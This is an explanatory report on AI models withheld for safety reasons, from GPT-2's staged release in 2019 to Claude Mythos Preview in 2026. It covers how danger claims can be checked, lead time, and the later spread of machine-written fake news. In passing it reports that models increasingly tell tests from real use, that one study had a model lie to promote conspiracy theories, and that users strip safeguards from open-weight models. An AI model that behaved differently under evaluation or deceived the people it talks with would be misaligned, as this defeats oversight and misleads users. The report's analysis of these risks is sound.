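# AI models withheld for safety reasons, 2019 to 2026: what happened to the warnings and to public trust

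## What withholding a model means and how a danger claim can be checked

Since 2019, AI companies have several times announced a new model, described what it could do, and then withheld it from the public, saying release would be dangerous. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, which writes text. Anthropic did it in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which finds and exploits software flaws. Between those years, developers withheld voice cloners and image and video generators for similar reasons.

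A withheld release is a model or capability that a developer announces but does not let the public use, citing safety. The stated reason matters because companies also keep unfinished work private for commercial reasons, and nobody takes that as a warning. A danger claim is the developer's accompanying account of what the model can do, who would misuse it, and what harm would follow.

### What there is to withhold

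A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers train a model on examples, up to trillions of them, instead of writing out the rules by which it works. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its simple processing units. Whatever the model has learned is in these weights. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished file costs next to nothing.

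A developer can still let people use a model without giving them the file. The user sends a request, the developer's computers run the model, and only the answer goes back. *Structured access*, a 2022 paper on this arrangement, groups two kinds of control under the term "controlled interaction" with the system's capabilities. One kind limits who may use the system and for what, and the other stops users from altering the system or building their own version to get round the rules.

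The options form a ladder. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted five years of releases into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. At the closed end nobody outside the company can touch the model; Gopher, a language model from Google's sister company DeepMind, was a case where outsiders knew of the system and could not try it. (There may be models further down that nobody outside has heard of.)

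The next level up is trusted access, where the developer gives the fuller version of a model only to vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other launch partners got Mythos Preview for defensive security work, as did more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a programme for security defenders two months earlier. A "withheld" model is therefore usually still available to some users.

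Gated access is wider. People use the model through the developer's service and under its rules, as with the image generator Midjourney. The developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts.

In a staged release, the developer publishes a model in steps and looks for harm between them. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way, in four sizes over nine months. A leak can cut the process short. Stability AI planned to host its image generator, Stable Diffusion, for a while before publishing the weights, but Solaiman records that they leaked after 12 days.

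The most open form of release is open weights, which anyone can download, run and change. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a developer can never undo this step, though it can always open a closed model later. Users can remove an open model's safeguards by training it further, and the developer cannot see what they do with it. Running a downloaded model can still require a lot of hardware. When Moonshot, another Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026, it recommended at least 64 specialised chips to run it.

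### The four parts of a danger claim

The statement "This model is too dangerous to release" makes at least four claims: the model has the dangerous ability, people would misuse it, the harm would exceed what existing tools allow, and holding the model back would gain useful time. Each claim can be true or false more or less independently of the others.

A claim about a model's ability is the easiest to check, because only the tester needs access to the model. An independent evaluator, a body outside the developer that tests a model and reports on it, can do this in private. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites one such result, in which Mythos Preview solved 73% of an official institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. But exercises are not live targets, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a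 test from real use, so a test can miss a dangerous ability. Most outsiders also cannot run the check. External researchers had no access to Mythos Preview and had to work with public models.

The risk of misuse depends heavily on who might misuse the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, from opportunists who act only when acting is easy. If a model is withheld, sophisticated attackers may still steal the weights, buy access through a middleman, train a copy on the model's answers, or use a comparable foreign model. Opportunists mostly wait for something free and simple. A danger claim about foreign intelligence services therefore needs different evidence from one about opportunists, and withholding probably does much more to hinder opportunists.

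On the evidence so far, danger claims tend to be weakest on added harm. The technical term is marginal risk, meaning how much a release raises the danger to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a six-step test for it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The analyst names the threat and the attackers, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of extra risk, assesses how easily new defences could meet it, and states the remaining uncertainties. They applied the test to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

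They worked through two cases and reached opposite conclusions. For programs that find software flaws, they judged the extra risk from open models low as of early 2024, because attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and there was no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. For faked sexual images of real people, they judged the extra risk considerable. Image-editing software could already produce such pictures, but a non-expert could now make them of a chosen person on a phone or laptop, and victims had already been harmed.

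A comparison like this goes out of date, and the 2024 judgement on software flaws was about much weaker models than those of 2026. Bengio and colleagues also point out that if each model adds only a little risk beyond what the previous one allowed, every release can pass while the total risk climbs.

A danger claim can be right about what a model can do and wrong about how much harm it would add. Suppose a company trains a model that can work out how to cut a copy of a door key from a photograph. It withholds the model, warning of a wave of burglaries. Independent locksmiths test a hundred copies and ninety-five open the lock, so the ability is real. But suppose also that a free program has done the same job for years, and that most burglars force a window anyway. The burglary rate does not change when a rival publishes an equally capable model, so the company's warning was wrong. If the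 free program instead needed a trained locksmith and an hour's work, while the model needed neither, the added harm would depend on how many would-be burglars lacked only the skill, and no one could find that number by testing the model.

### Lead time, and whether anyone can use it

The case for withholding a model usually rests on delay. Lead time is the time between the announcement of a withheld capability and the day anyone can get an equal one elsewhere. It differs from how long the developer withholds the model. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it, but the lead time would have ended sooner if someone else had published an equal model first.

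Lead time always runs out, because a fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reproduce. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy writer Helen Toner makes this the centre of her argument against trying to block the spread of models with dangerous abilities indefinitely. She calls the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what is coming and can prepare. Anthropic seems to have viewed Mythos Preview similarly. Willison (2026), a software developer writing on the day of the announcement, quoted the company's view that such capabilities would soon spread.

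Commey reports the nearest thing to a measurement of the buffer's length, which comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In July 2026 the institute found that leading open-weight models performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In tests run between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. These figures compare test scores and release dates, so they do not show how long any particular attacker has to wait.

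Whether a given period is useful depends on what defenders can do with it. In software they can do a lot, though slowly: find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it, and wait for people to install it. An attacker needs only one working exploit. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model this race as a game and find that the gap between the two sides matters more than the level they share. Releasing a model to both at once leaves the attacker's shorter path intact. Keeping it from both opens no gap either. Early access for defenders alone does open one. (Their estimates of each side's abilities come from a panel of language models, so the direction of the result deserves more weight than its size.)

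Commey writes the condition down exactly. Chosen defenders get the model immediately and finish deploying their protection at time *T*<sub>P</sub>. Attackers obtain an adequate substitute at time *T*<sub>S</sub>. The developer releases the model to everyone at time *τ*. The head start has worked only if *T*<sub>P</sub> comes before both of the others. If defenders finish at a constant average rate *μ* and attackers succeed at a constant average rate *λ*, the chance of that is

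*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e<sup>−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*</sup>)

Commey's illustrative attacker needs a little over a year on average (*λ* = 0.95 per year). If defenders need half a year (*μ* = 2), a six-month window works 52% of the time. Doubling the window to a year raises that to 64%, and no window, however long, can raise it above 68%, because some attackers arrive first. Keeping the window at six months but halving the defenders' time raises it to 74%. On these numbers, faster patching helps more than longer secrecy, though, as Commey admits, nobody has measured the real rates.

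All this assumes that there is something to patch. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against borrowing their intuitions from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often favours the defence. It is much less clear how a few extra months would help someone defend against a cloned voice that sounds like their daughter.

### The preparedness paradox, and why release is the test

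If a developer warns about a model, withholds it, and nothing bad happens, either the warning was wrong or the precautions worked, and outsiders can't easily tell which. This is the preparedness paradox, in which successful precautions make a warning look unnecessary afterwards. (People often call it the prevention paradox, but in epidemiology that term means that most cases of a disease can come from the many people at low or moderate risk rather than the few at high risk.) For example, before the year 2000, programmers repaired old software that could not handle the new date. Because of these repairs, little broke, and some people later called the whole effort an overreaction.

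If withholding a model prevents harm, the absence of harm doesn't show that the warning was wrong. But people whose warnings were wrong can also claim that withholding prevented the harm. Usually the danger claim can be tested only when the developer releases the model or a rival releases an equal one. Until then, misuse and added harm remain predictions. Once anyone can get the ability, withholding no longer prevents anything, and the harm should appear if the claim was right.

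Even this test has flaws. A model may do little harm because defenders used the lead time well, but crediting the warning for that requires finding the actual patches and precautions. The public version may also have safeguards that the withheld one lacked. Harm can also go unnoticed. With open weights, as Tse and colleagues point out, developers can neither monitor use nor trace a particular misuse back to its source. A lack of reported harm after release counts against a danger claim, but how much depends on the quality of the records.

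Outsiders could more easily check a danger claim against events if the developer committed itself to specifics in advance. Commey proposes that the developer name the groups it expects to delay, list each group's other routes to the same ability, and say what protection will be in place by when. It should also say what would make it reconsider the decision, such as new foreign model weights or a sharp fall in running costs.

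### Who believes what

In discussions of these warnings, "the public" covers several groups with very different access to the evidence. AI researchers can judge a technical claim, though often without access to the model. Officials can sometimes have a government institute test the model. Journalists rely largely on the company's announcement and on what outside experts can say about it, and most citizens get the news from journalists. A poll of citizens is poor evidence of what researchers think, and vice versa.

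People can also believe three separate things: that the danger is real, that the company means what it says, and that the company can be trusted to decide who gets the model and when.

Companies' incentives are a reasonable basis for doubting their sincerity. Commey notes that controlled access protects a company's subscription revenue and its hold over users, whether or not it improves anyone's security. Withholding a model is therefore weak evidence of good faith, at least where the company still sells access, though this does not show that any given warning is advertising. Commercial incentives can also lead companies to release too much, when openness wins users and the harm from misuse falls on other people. Toner describes another source of distrust. She suspects that some people who argue for restriction talk about hackers and terrorists because their real worry, AI that escapes human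 control, sounds wacky, and they end up less credible than if they had said what they meant.

Even a sincere company may not deserve trust as a decision-maker. Solaiman argues that developers probably know their systems best, but that judging the effects on society takes a range of expertise that one organisation rarely has, and that closed release concentrates power in a few rich firms. A security engineer at a small hospital could believe that Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview was accurate and sincere, and still object to Anthropic choosing whose software got protected first.

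## 2019: OpenAI holds back GPT-2 and releases it in steps

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research lab in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2. A language model learns to guess the next word of a text from the words before it, and can write whole passages by doing this repeatedly. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 learned from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of, and the full model had 1.5 billion parameters. It used much the same method as its predecessor, GPT, but had more than ten times as many parameters and learned from more than ten times as much text.

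The results still surprised people. Given two sentences about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 continued the story in the style of a newspaper and included a named biologist from the University of La Paz. But it was unreliable. About half of its attempts on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable, and it did worse on technical subjects. It also sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

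### What OpenAI wrote, and what the headlines made of it

OpenAI published a technical paper and a small version of the model with 124 million parameters, but withheld the larger versions, the training code and the training text. It cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and listed four such uses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money).

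OpenAI's claim about the danger was modest. It called the decision to hold back the model an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the issue. It did not estimate how much harm GPT-2 would add to what human trolls already did, or say how long a delay would be enough. It promised only to discuss the matter again in six months.

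OpenAI withheld GPT-2 partly to set an example. In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis that draws on interviews with the people involved, Shevlane reports that, according to a senior OpenAI employee, samples of fake news about Theresa May and Miley Cyrus had alarmed people in the lab, but withholding the model was also "a symbolic thing". In January 2019, Google researchers had listed long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of their own related model. The OpenAI staff did not expect Google to dwell on the risks, and wanted to be the first to frame the subject.

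The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. It seems to come from a Guardian headline, which survives in Slashdot's *New AI Fake Text Generator May Be Too Dangerous To Release*, with "say creators" at the end. The next day, the Independent ran *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), which dropped the "may be" and attributed the claim to the creators. Nieman Lab's *A new AI fake-news generator may be "too dangerous to release"* (2019) already had the phrase in quotation marks.

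OpenAI had briefed a few journalists in advance, so someone there may have told them the model was too dangerous to release. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, was more tentative in the Guardian remarks repeated in BetaNews' *OpenAI's 'deepfakes for text', GPT2, may be too dangerous to be released*. He said that the lab had to experiment to find out what the model could do, and that many outsiders were better at imagining malicious uses. The headline was a fair guess at what withholding a model implies, but it dropped both the doubt and the word "experiment". The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* complained that most of the reporting was careful but the headlines were not, and that people who only scrolled past the headlines probably still believed them. The headline claim was stronger than the one OpenAI put in writing, so it is a poor basis for judging the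 2019 warning.

### Four steps in nine months

In February it was not clear whether OpenAI would release larger versions. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second version, with 355 million parameters. (OpenAI first counted the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so accounts from 2019 use both the original and corrected figures.) OpenAI judged that this version carried more risk than the smallest but substantially less than the largest, and that many groups could already train something similar. It also published a large collection of text generated by all four versions so that others could work on detecting such text.

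OpenAI released the version with 774 million parameters in August. By then, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), it had seen several useful applications, such as code completion, and had found no attempts at malicious use. It had also spoken to more than five groups that had rebuilt GPT-2. But in an early study at Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI wrote that such results made it generally more cautious about releasing language models, and that misuse of this version could still change its plan for the last step.

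OpenAI released the full model on 5 November. It argued that readers found the model's text only marginally more credible than the August version's, and that no strong evidence of misuse had appeared. Other developers had published larger models since August, so withholding GPT-2 any longer would have offered little protection. OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its staged release to give the field a complete test case. A senior employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision.

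### What the partner studies measured

OpenAI let four university groups study the larger versions of GPT-2 before releasing them to the public. OpenAI's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), summarises the contract. Partners had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and needed written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The outside studies were therefore not fully independent. The report's appendices include results from two of them.

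Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell tested how credible people found news stories written by GPT-2. OpenAI had three versions of the model continue the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, 300 times each. A program removed advertisements from the output, but nobody picked out the best stories. For each version, 200 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The version with 355 million parameters averaged 6.07, the version with 774 million averaged 6.72, and the full model averaged 6.91. The increase from the smallest version to the middle one was statistically significant, but the increase from the middle one to the full model was not. Some readers suspected fake news, but none indicated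 that they thought a machine had written it.

OpenAI took the small second gap in credibility scores as a reason to publish the full model. But the larger increase had come with the version it had already released in August, so the small last increase did not show that the total was small. The study also used only one news topic and reported no score for a human-written story. Credibility scores also don't measure influence, since a reader can find a story about a cargo ship believable without changing any opinions.

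Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2, training each one further on a smaller set of texts. The four sets were manifestos by white supremacist attackers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist writings and Marxist-Leninist writings. The researchers then generated about 50 passages from each model, starting with the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and feeding the last sentence back in three times. Counts of distinctive words and automatic sorting by topic showed that each model mostly kept to the ideology of its training texts. However, one white supremacist passage attacked Christianity for several lines, apparently because one of the manifestos had set out such arguments to rebut them.

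This showed that an extremist group with some technical skill could make GPT-2 produce its kind of propaganda. The researchers had not yet tested whether such text could persuade or recruit anyone, or compared it with what the groups' own writers produced. They had good evidence that GPT-2 could generate propaganda, but almost none about whether this would increase the harm such groups cause.

The added harm depended partly on whether anyone could spot the text. Solaiman and colleagues tested a simple detector based on words and pairs of words. It was right 88% of the time for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% for the largest when the model's choice of words was unrestricted, compared with 50% for guessing. A stronger detector reached about 95% on the full model. OpenAI thought that a detector in everyday use would need at least 99.9%, because lower accuracy can produce many false alarms.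 If a machine wrote 100 out of 10,000 posts and a detector classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so about five in six flags would be wrong. Short posts were harder to classify, and accuracy passed 90% only at around 70 words.

Fine-tuning made generated text harder to detect. The Middlebury team tried a public detector, which missed most of the text from their fine-tuned extremist models. But it almost never mislabeled human writing as machine-generated, so if it flagged even one or two per cent of a network's posts, an investigator would have grounds for suspicion. Websites could also catch fake campaigns in ways that don't depend on who or what wrote the posts, such as noticing many accounts behind one internet address.

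### How outsiders rebuilt the model

In late May, Rowan Zellers and colleagues from the University of Washington and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI made the first public challenge to OpenAI's policy. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) concluded that releasing models that could generate fake news was safe and "perhaps even imperative", because defenders needed them. The team had built Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 but trained on news articles, which users could steer by supplying a headline and a web address. Test readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team also built detectors, and found that the best models for generating fake news were also the best at recognising it. The largest detector was right 92% of the time.

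The strength of this argument depends on whether a detector has to be built from the generator, and OpenAI's best one was not. Solaiman and colleagues built it on RoBERTa, a model made to analyse text rather than write it, and it did better than a detector of similar capacity built on GPT-2. It needed samples of GPT-2's writing, but a developer can publish samples without releasing the model. However, defenders can't learn from a fixed set of samples what an attacker's fine-tuned version would write, and the Middlebury results suggest that this matters a good deal. Detectors are also useless unless websites run them, as Zellers conceded to Shevlane.

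At first, Grover's makers only partly followed their own argument. They published the training code, the smaller generators and all the detectors, and sent the largest generator to researchers who asked by email. Zellers vetted the applicants by searching for their names on Google. The team released everything in September.

OpenAI's decision to keep researchers out helped produce the copies that undermined that decision. Zellers's group might not have built Grover if it had been able to study GPT-2. Zellers told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered the group only a restricted demonstration of one of the smaller withheld versions, without the weights.

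In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, nearly ended the delay on his own. He announced that he had replicated the full model and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimates that he spent around 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. A Google research programme gave him free computing power, which he later estimated was worth about $43,000.

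Clark called Leahy within a day or so and explained in more detail how propagandists might use the model. Leahy was still inclined to publish, but he changed his mind after talking to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. The researcher did not think GPT-2 would do much harm. He argued that AI developers would one day need to be able to take their time over a dangerous system, and that the field should not get used to punishing those who did. Leahy agreed at once and did not release the model. His copy turned out to be not nearly as good as the original, and in *Addendum* he admitted to several beginner's mistakes in how he had measured it.

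On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language models, published OpenGPT-2, a replica of GPT-2 with all 1.5 billion parameters. *OpenGPT-2*, their paper with colleagues, describes how they adapted Grover's code and rebuilt the training text from links on Reddit. They valued the computing for one training run at about $50,000, but Google again supplied it free. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted to show off its own chips, and that a patient person could do the job for under $10,000. On standard tests of how well a model predicts text, OpenGPT-2 generally scored slightly below the full GPT-2 and above the 774-million-parameter version. The students argued that if two beginners could do this, many others could too, so withholding the model did little for security. In September the software company Salesforce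 released CTRL, which was slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer.

If OpenGPT-2 matched GPT-2, OpenAI's lead lasted 189 days, from 14 February to 22 August. OpenAI released its own full model 75 days later. Shevlane estimates that a malicious user would have been delayed by four to seven months, presumably giving a range because it is debatable which copy was the first to be good enough.

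That was longer than the critics had predicted. A professor at New York University thought that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results in a month or two. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, expected it to take at least a couple of months. Leahy's work that spring shows they were about right on how hard the task was. Much of the extra time passed because people who could have published a large model chose not to. The software company Hugging Face and the Israeli firm AI21 explicitly followed OpenAI's schedule, although AI21 thought the worry about fake news was overdone. The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 but withheld the weights. An OpenAI employee said this was to avoid bad publicity.

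### The quarrel among researchers

Howard, who had helped develop some of the techniques behind such models, wrote the day after the announcement that academic specialists had reacted mostly with hostility. They said GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to attract attention.

Some facts supported the charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity. Reporters got to try the model before other scientists did, and in 2019 OpenAI was moving away from its non-profit status and looking for investors. Shevlane adds that a lab can hardly warn of a new danger without also claiming credit for a new ability, so researchers who watched each other for exaggeration took the warning as a boast. But OpenAI hedged its written claim heavily, and a company that only wanted headlines would have had little reason to spend the next nine months on monitoring, contracts and reports. This evidence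 doesn't settle what OpenAI's motives were, though they were probably mixed.

Specialists had objected that GPT-2 was nothing new. Howard agreed that it involved no real leap in method, but he thought they had missed the point. Every layperson he had spoken to was stunned by it, and he believed the hard part of technology is often showing that a thing can be done. By that reasoning, OpenAI gave away something valuable by announcing GPT-2, even while it withheld the model.

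The objection about open science was more substantial. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* appealed to the lab to publish, and Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Howard guessed that reproducing GPT-2 might cost up to $100,000 with trial and error, so withholding it would stop small organisations but not a foreign government determined to swing an election. He still liked the idea of gaining some time, but said he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

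OpenAI defended its decision mainly as preparation for what came after GPT-2. Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need many past examples of how to handle risky research, and that if none existed, somebody had to create them. A colleague told Shevlane that people had to start changing their habits while it still looked like a joke, or they would not be ready in five years. Some outsiders accepted this argument but little else. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought the staged release achieved little for GPT-2, which was easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual process but questioned the fanfare.

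Other companies followed OpenAI's lead, which is evidence that practice can shape habits. But the warning was hard to interpret. People don't mind a rehearsal if they know it is one, but OpenAI was in effect rehearsing how to withhold a dangerous model while also saying that GPT-2 itself might pose a small danger. The announcement explained this to anyone who read it to the end, but most people saw only the headlines.

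The people who made the decision have since drawn different lessons from it. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a 2024 essay in which Clark wrote that people can be right about what is coming and still have little chance of getting the timing right, which is a big problem for anyone who justifies present policy by imagined future risks. Willison notes that by then, training a model of GPT-2's class cost around $20. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, defended it in March 2025 after OpenAI published an account that treated the caution as excessive. He replied that many security experts had thanked the lab at the time (Fortune, 2025). He feared a rule that nobody may hold a model back without overwhelming proof of imminent danger.

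### "No strong evidence of misuse"

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". According to Solaiman and colleagues, staff had watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns, and had talked to security experts and to defence and intelligence officials. They found some discussion of misuse and a small number of explicit plans, but nobody writing code to carry them out. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and by mid-May there was less such talk. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion, so the warning may have given a few people the idea.

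This is fairly good evidence about unskilled opportunists, because they tend to talk in public. OpenAI found less activity from them than it had expected, partly because it was still difficult to get GPT-2 to write convincing messages without a person checking them.

Forum monitoring is much weaker evidence about anyone else. State agencies and organised criminals do not usually plan on public message boards, and the report concedes that it could not rule out work by such groups. It also mentions that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. Watching forums for plans is also a poor way to find the generated text itself. If somebody had used GPT-2 to write a few thousand product reviews, the reviews might have been the only trace, and OpenAI's own tests had shown how hard it is to recognise short texts as machine-written.

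Until 22 August the public could not download anything equal to the full model, so the lack of observed misuse up to then is equally consistent with a harmless model and a successful delay. Only the last 75 days of the staged release test the claim that the model was dangerous. OpenGPT-2, CTRL and the full Grover were free to download for part or all of that time, and OpenAI still saw no campaign that used them. Withholding GPT-2 cannot explain that, and it counts against any fear of immediate, widespread misuse. But 75 days is not long to build a spam or propaganda business around a new tool. OpenAI itself expected misuse to become more likely as the text became more reliable and coherent, and the models of the next few years were much better at both.

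## 2020 to 2026: Did machine-written text do the harm predicted in 2019?

Seventy-five days was too short to test OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, but there are now seven more years of evidence. Developers built far stronger text generators, and every attempt to restrict them ended. Since 2023, anyone who wants to flood the internet with fake text has had free tools much better than GPT-2.

### How the restrictions ended

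OpenAI never published the weights of its next model, GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Instead, it began offering gated access in June 2020. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) noted that the lab had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology to businesses. OpenAI argued that gated access was safer than publishing the weights because it could adjust access if an application proved harmful. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, OpenAI promised to cut off anyone who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking popular support for a cause).

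There was more evidence for the fear of fake news when GPT-3 came out in 2020 than there had been in 2019. In OpenAI's own test, readers could tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

OpenAI required developers to join a waiting list until 18 November 2021. SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that OpenAI credited new safety features, including a free filter for abusive text, for ending the requirement. OpenAI also reviewed customers' applications before launch and monitored them for misuse.

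OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reported that misuse in the first two years of gated access often differed from what the company had feared most. OpenAI had prepared for disinformation campaigns, and also found racist role-play and advertisements for dubious medical products.

Meanwhile, Connor Leahy, who in 2019 had decided against publishing his replica of GPT-2, co-founded EleutherAI in July 2020 to build open equivalents of GPT-3. The first freely downloadable model of the same size was probably BLOOM, which an international group of researchers published in July 2022. By that measure, OpenAI's lead lasted about two years, compared with about six months for GPT-2. But OpenAI had ended the waiting list by then, so people could already use GPT-3 under the company's rules.

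Google announced LaMDA, a model built for conversation, in May 2021, but kept it from the public because it could state falsehoods and repeat offensive stereotypes. From August 2022, Google let a limited number of people try narrow demonstrations. On 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot based on a successor to GPT-3, as a "research preview" to gather feedback. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff in December that Google had more reputation to lose than a small startup and had to move more cautiously. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Bard could still state falsehoods, and had already made a factual error in one of its first advertisements.

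Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to approved researchers, under a non-commercial licence that it said would prevent misuse. About a week later someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan. In June two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, warning that the leak could lead to spam, fraud and harassment. In July Meta itself published the weights of Llama 2, free for most commercial uses.

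Other companies, including France's Mistral and several Chinese developers, later released open-weight models too. In August 2025 OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Fake news was no longer the main worry, and before the release OpenAI tested how far someone could retrain the models to help with biological weapons or hacking.

None of these restrictions ended because someone showed the danger wasn't real. Google ended its restrictions because of a competitor, and Meta's ended because of a leak. OpenAI did give safety reasons for opening up GPT-3, but they concerned its filters and monitoring, which nobody can impose on a downloaded model.

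### Fake news

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found 49 sites filled with machine-written articles in its first count in 2023, according to iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites*. By 17 March 2026 the number had reached 3,006, according to *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues. The Decoder reported that the count had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. At that rate it would double again in six to ten months.

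Some of this growth probably comes from better detection. In 2023 some sites could be identified because their articles included text identifying the writer as an AI. NewsGuard (2026) now combines its analysts' work with detection software from Pangram Labs, and offers the resulting list to advertisers and platforms. The count also doesn't reflect how many people read each site.

Many of the sites' owners want advertising money and don't much care whether the stories are true. OpenAI was right to warn in 2019 about misleading news articles, but it had imagined them coming from people who set out to deceive. Advertisers can cut off the income of a site that invents a celebrity's death for clicks by refusing to appear on it. That would do little against a propaganda campaign run by a foreign government that doesn't need the income.

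A language model can mislead people when told to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could substantially raise or lower belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants also rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative, and trusted AI more afterward.

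But correcting the participants afterward reversed the effect, and instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. The misled participants did little to spread the idea when the researchers asked them to write mock social media posts. Refusals and instructions to be accurate, however, protect people only where a developer controls the model, and a propagandist can choose a model that has neither.

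Reports from AI companies give some idea of how much real propagandists have gained from using their models. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert campaigns run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models. The models helped them write more posts in better English, but OpenAI found no sign that this had meaningfully enlarged their audiences. In 2025 Anthropic reported on a commercial operation that used its model Claude to run more than a hundred fake political accounts and to choose when each should comment or share. These accounts had contact with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

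A company can only report on campaigns it catches on its own service, so these reports probably miss the more careful operators and everyone who uses open weights. In 2026 NewsGuard, an outside investigator, found a network of 294 fake accounts on the social network Threads that posed as people looking for dates and aimed to push Taiwanese voters towards China. An outside investigator can show that such accounts are fake without being able to show who or what wrote the posts.

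### Fake people

OpenAI had also warned of impersonation and faked posts. The best early test came from Max Weiss, a 21-year-old Harvard student who flooded government websites with bot comments. He had seen how much advocacy groups valued the US government's public consultations. According to Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020), he wanted the agencies to understand how easily someone could manipulate them.

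Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes how he trained GPT-2 further on older public comments and had a program submit its output to a consultation on Idaho's plans for Medicaid, the health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Between 26 and 30 October 2019 the program submitted 1,001 comments, 55.3% of all those received. Weiss then withdrew them. He also asked 108 people, who had first practised on easier examples, to tell a sample of these comments from the others. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than guessing.

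In 2017, before GPT-2, programs produced more than 21 million of the 22 million comments on US internet rules. These programs filled in templates. With eight slots in a sentence and three phrases for each slot, a program can write 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561, versions of it. Analysts could later work out the templates and identify the fakes. GPT-2 added to the harm by making the fakes undetectable, because its comments had no template to find.

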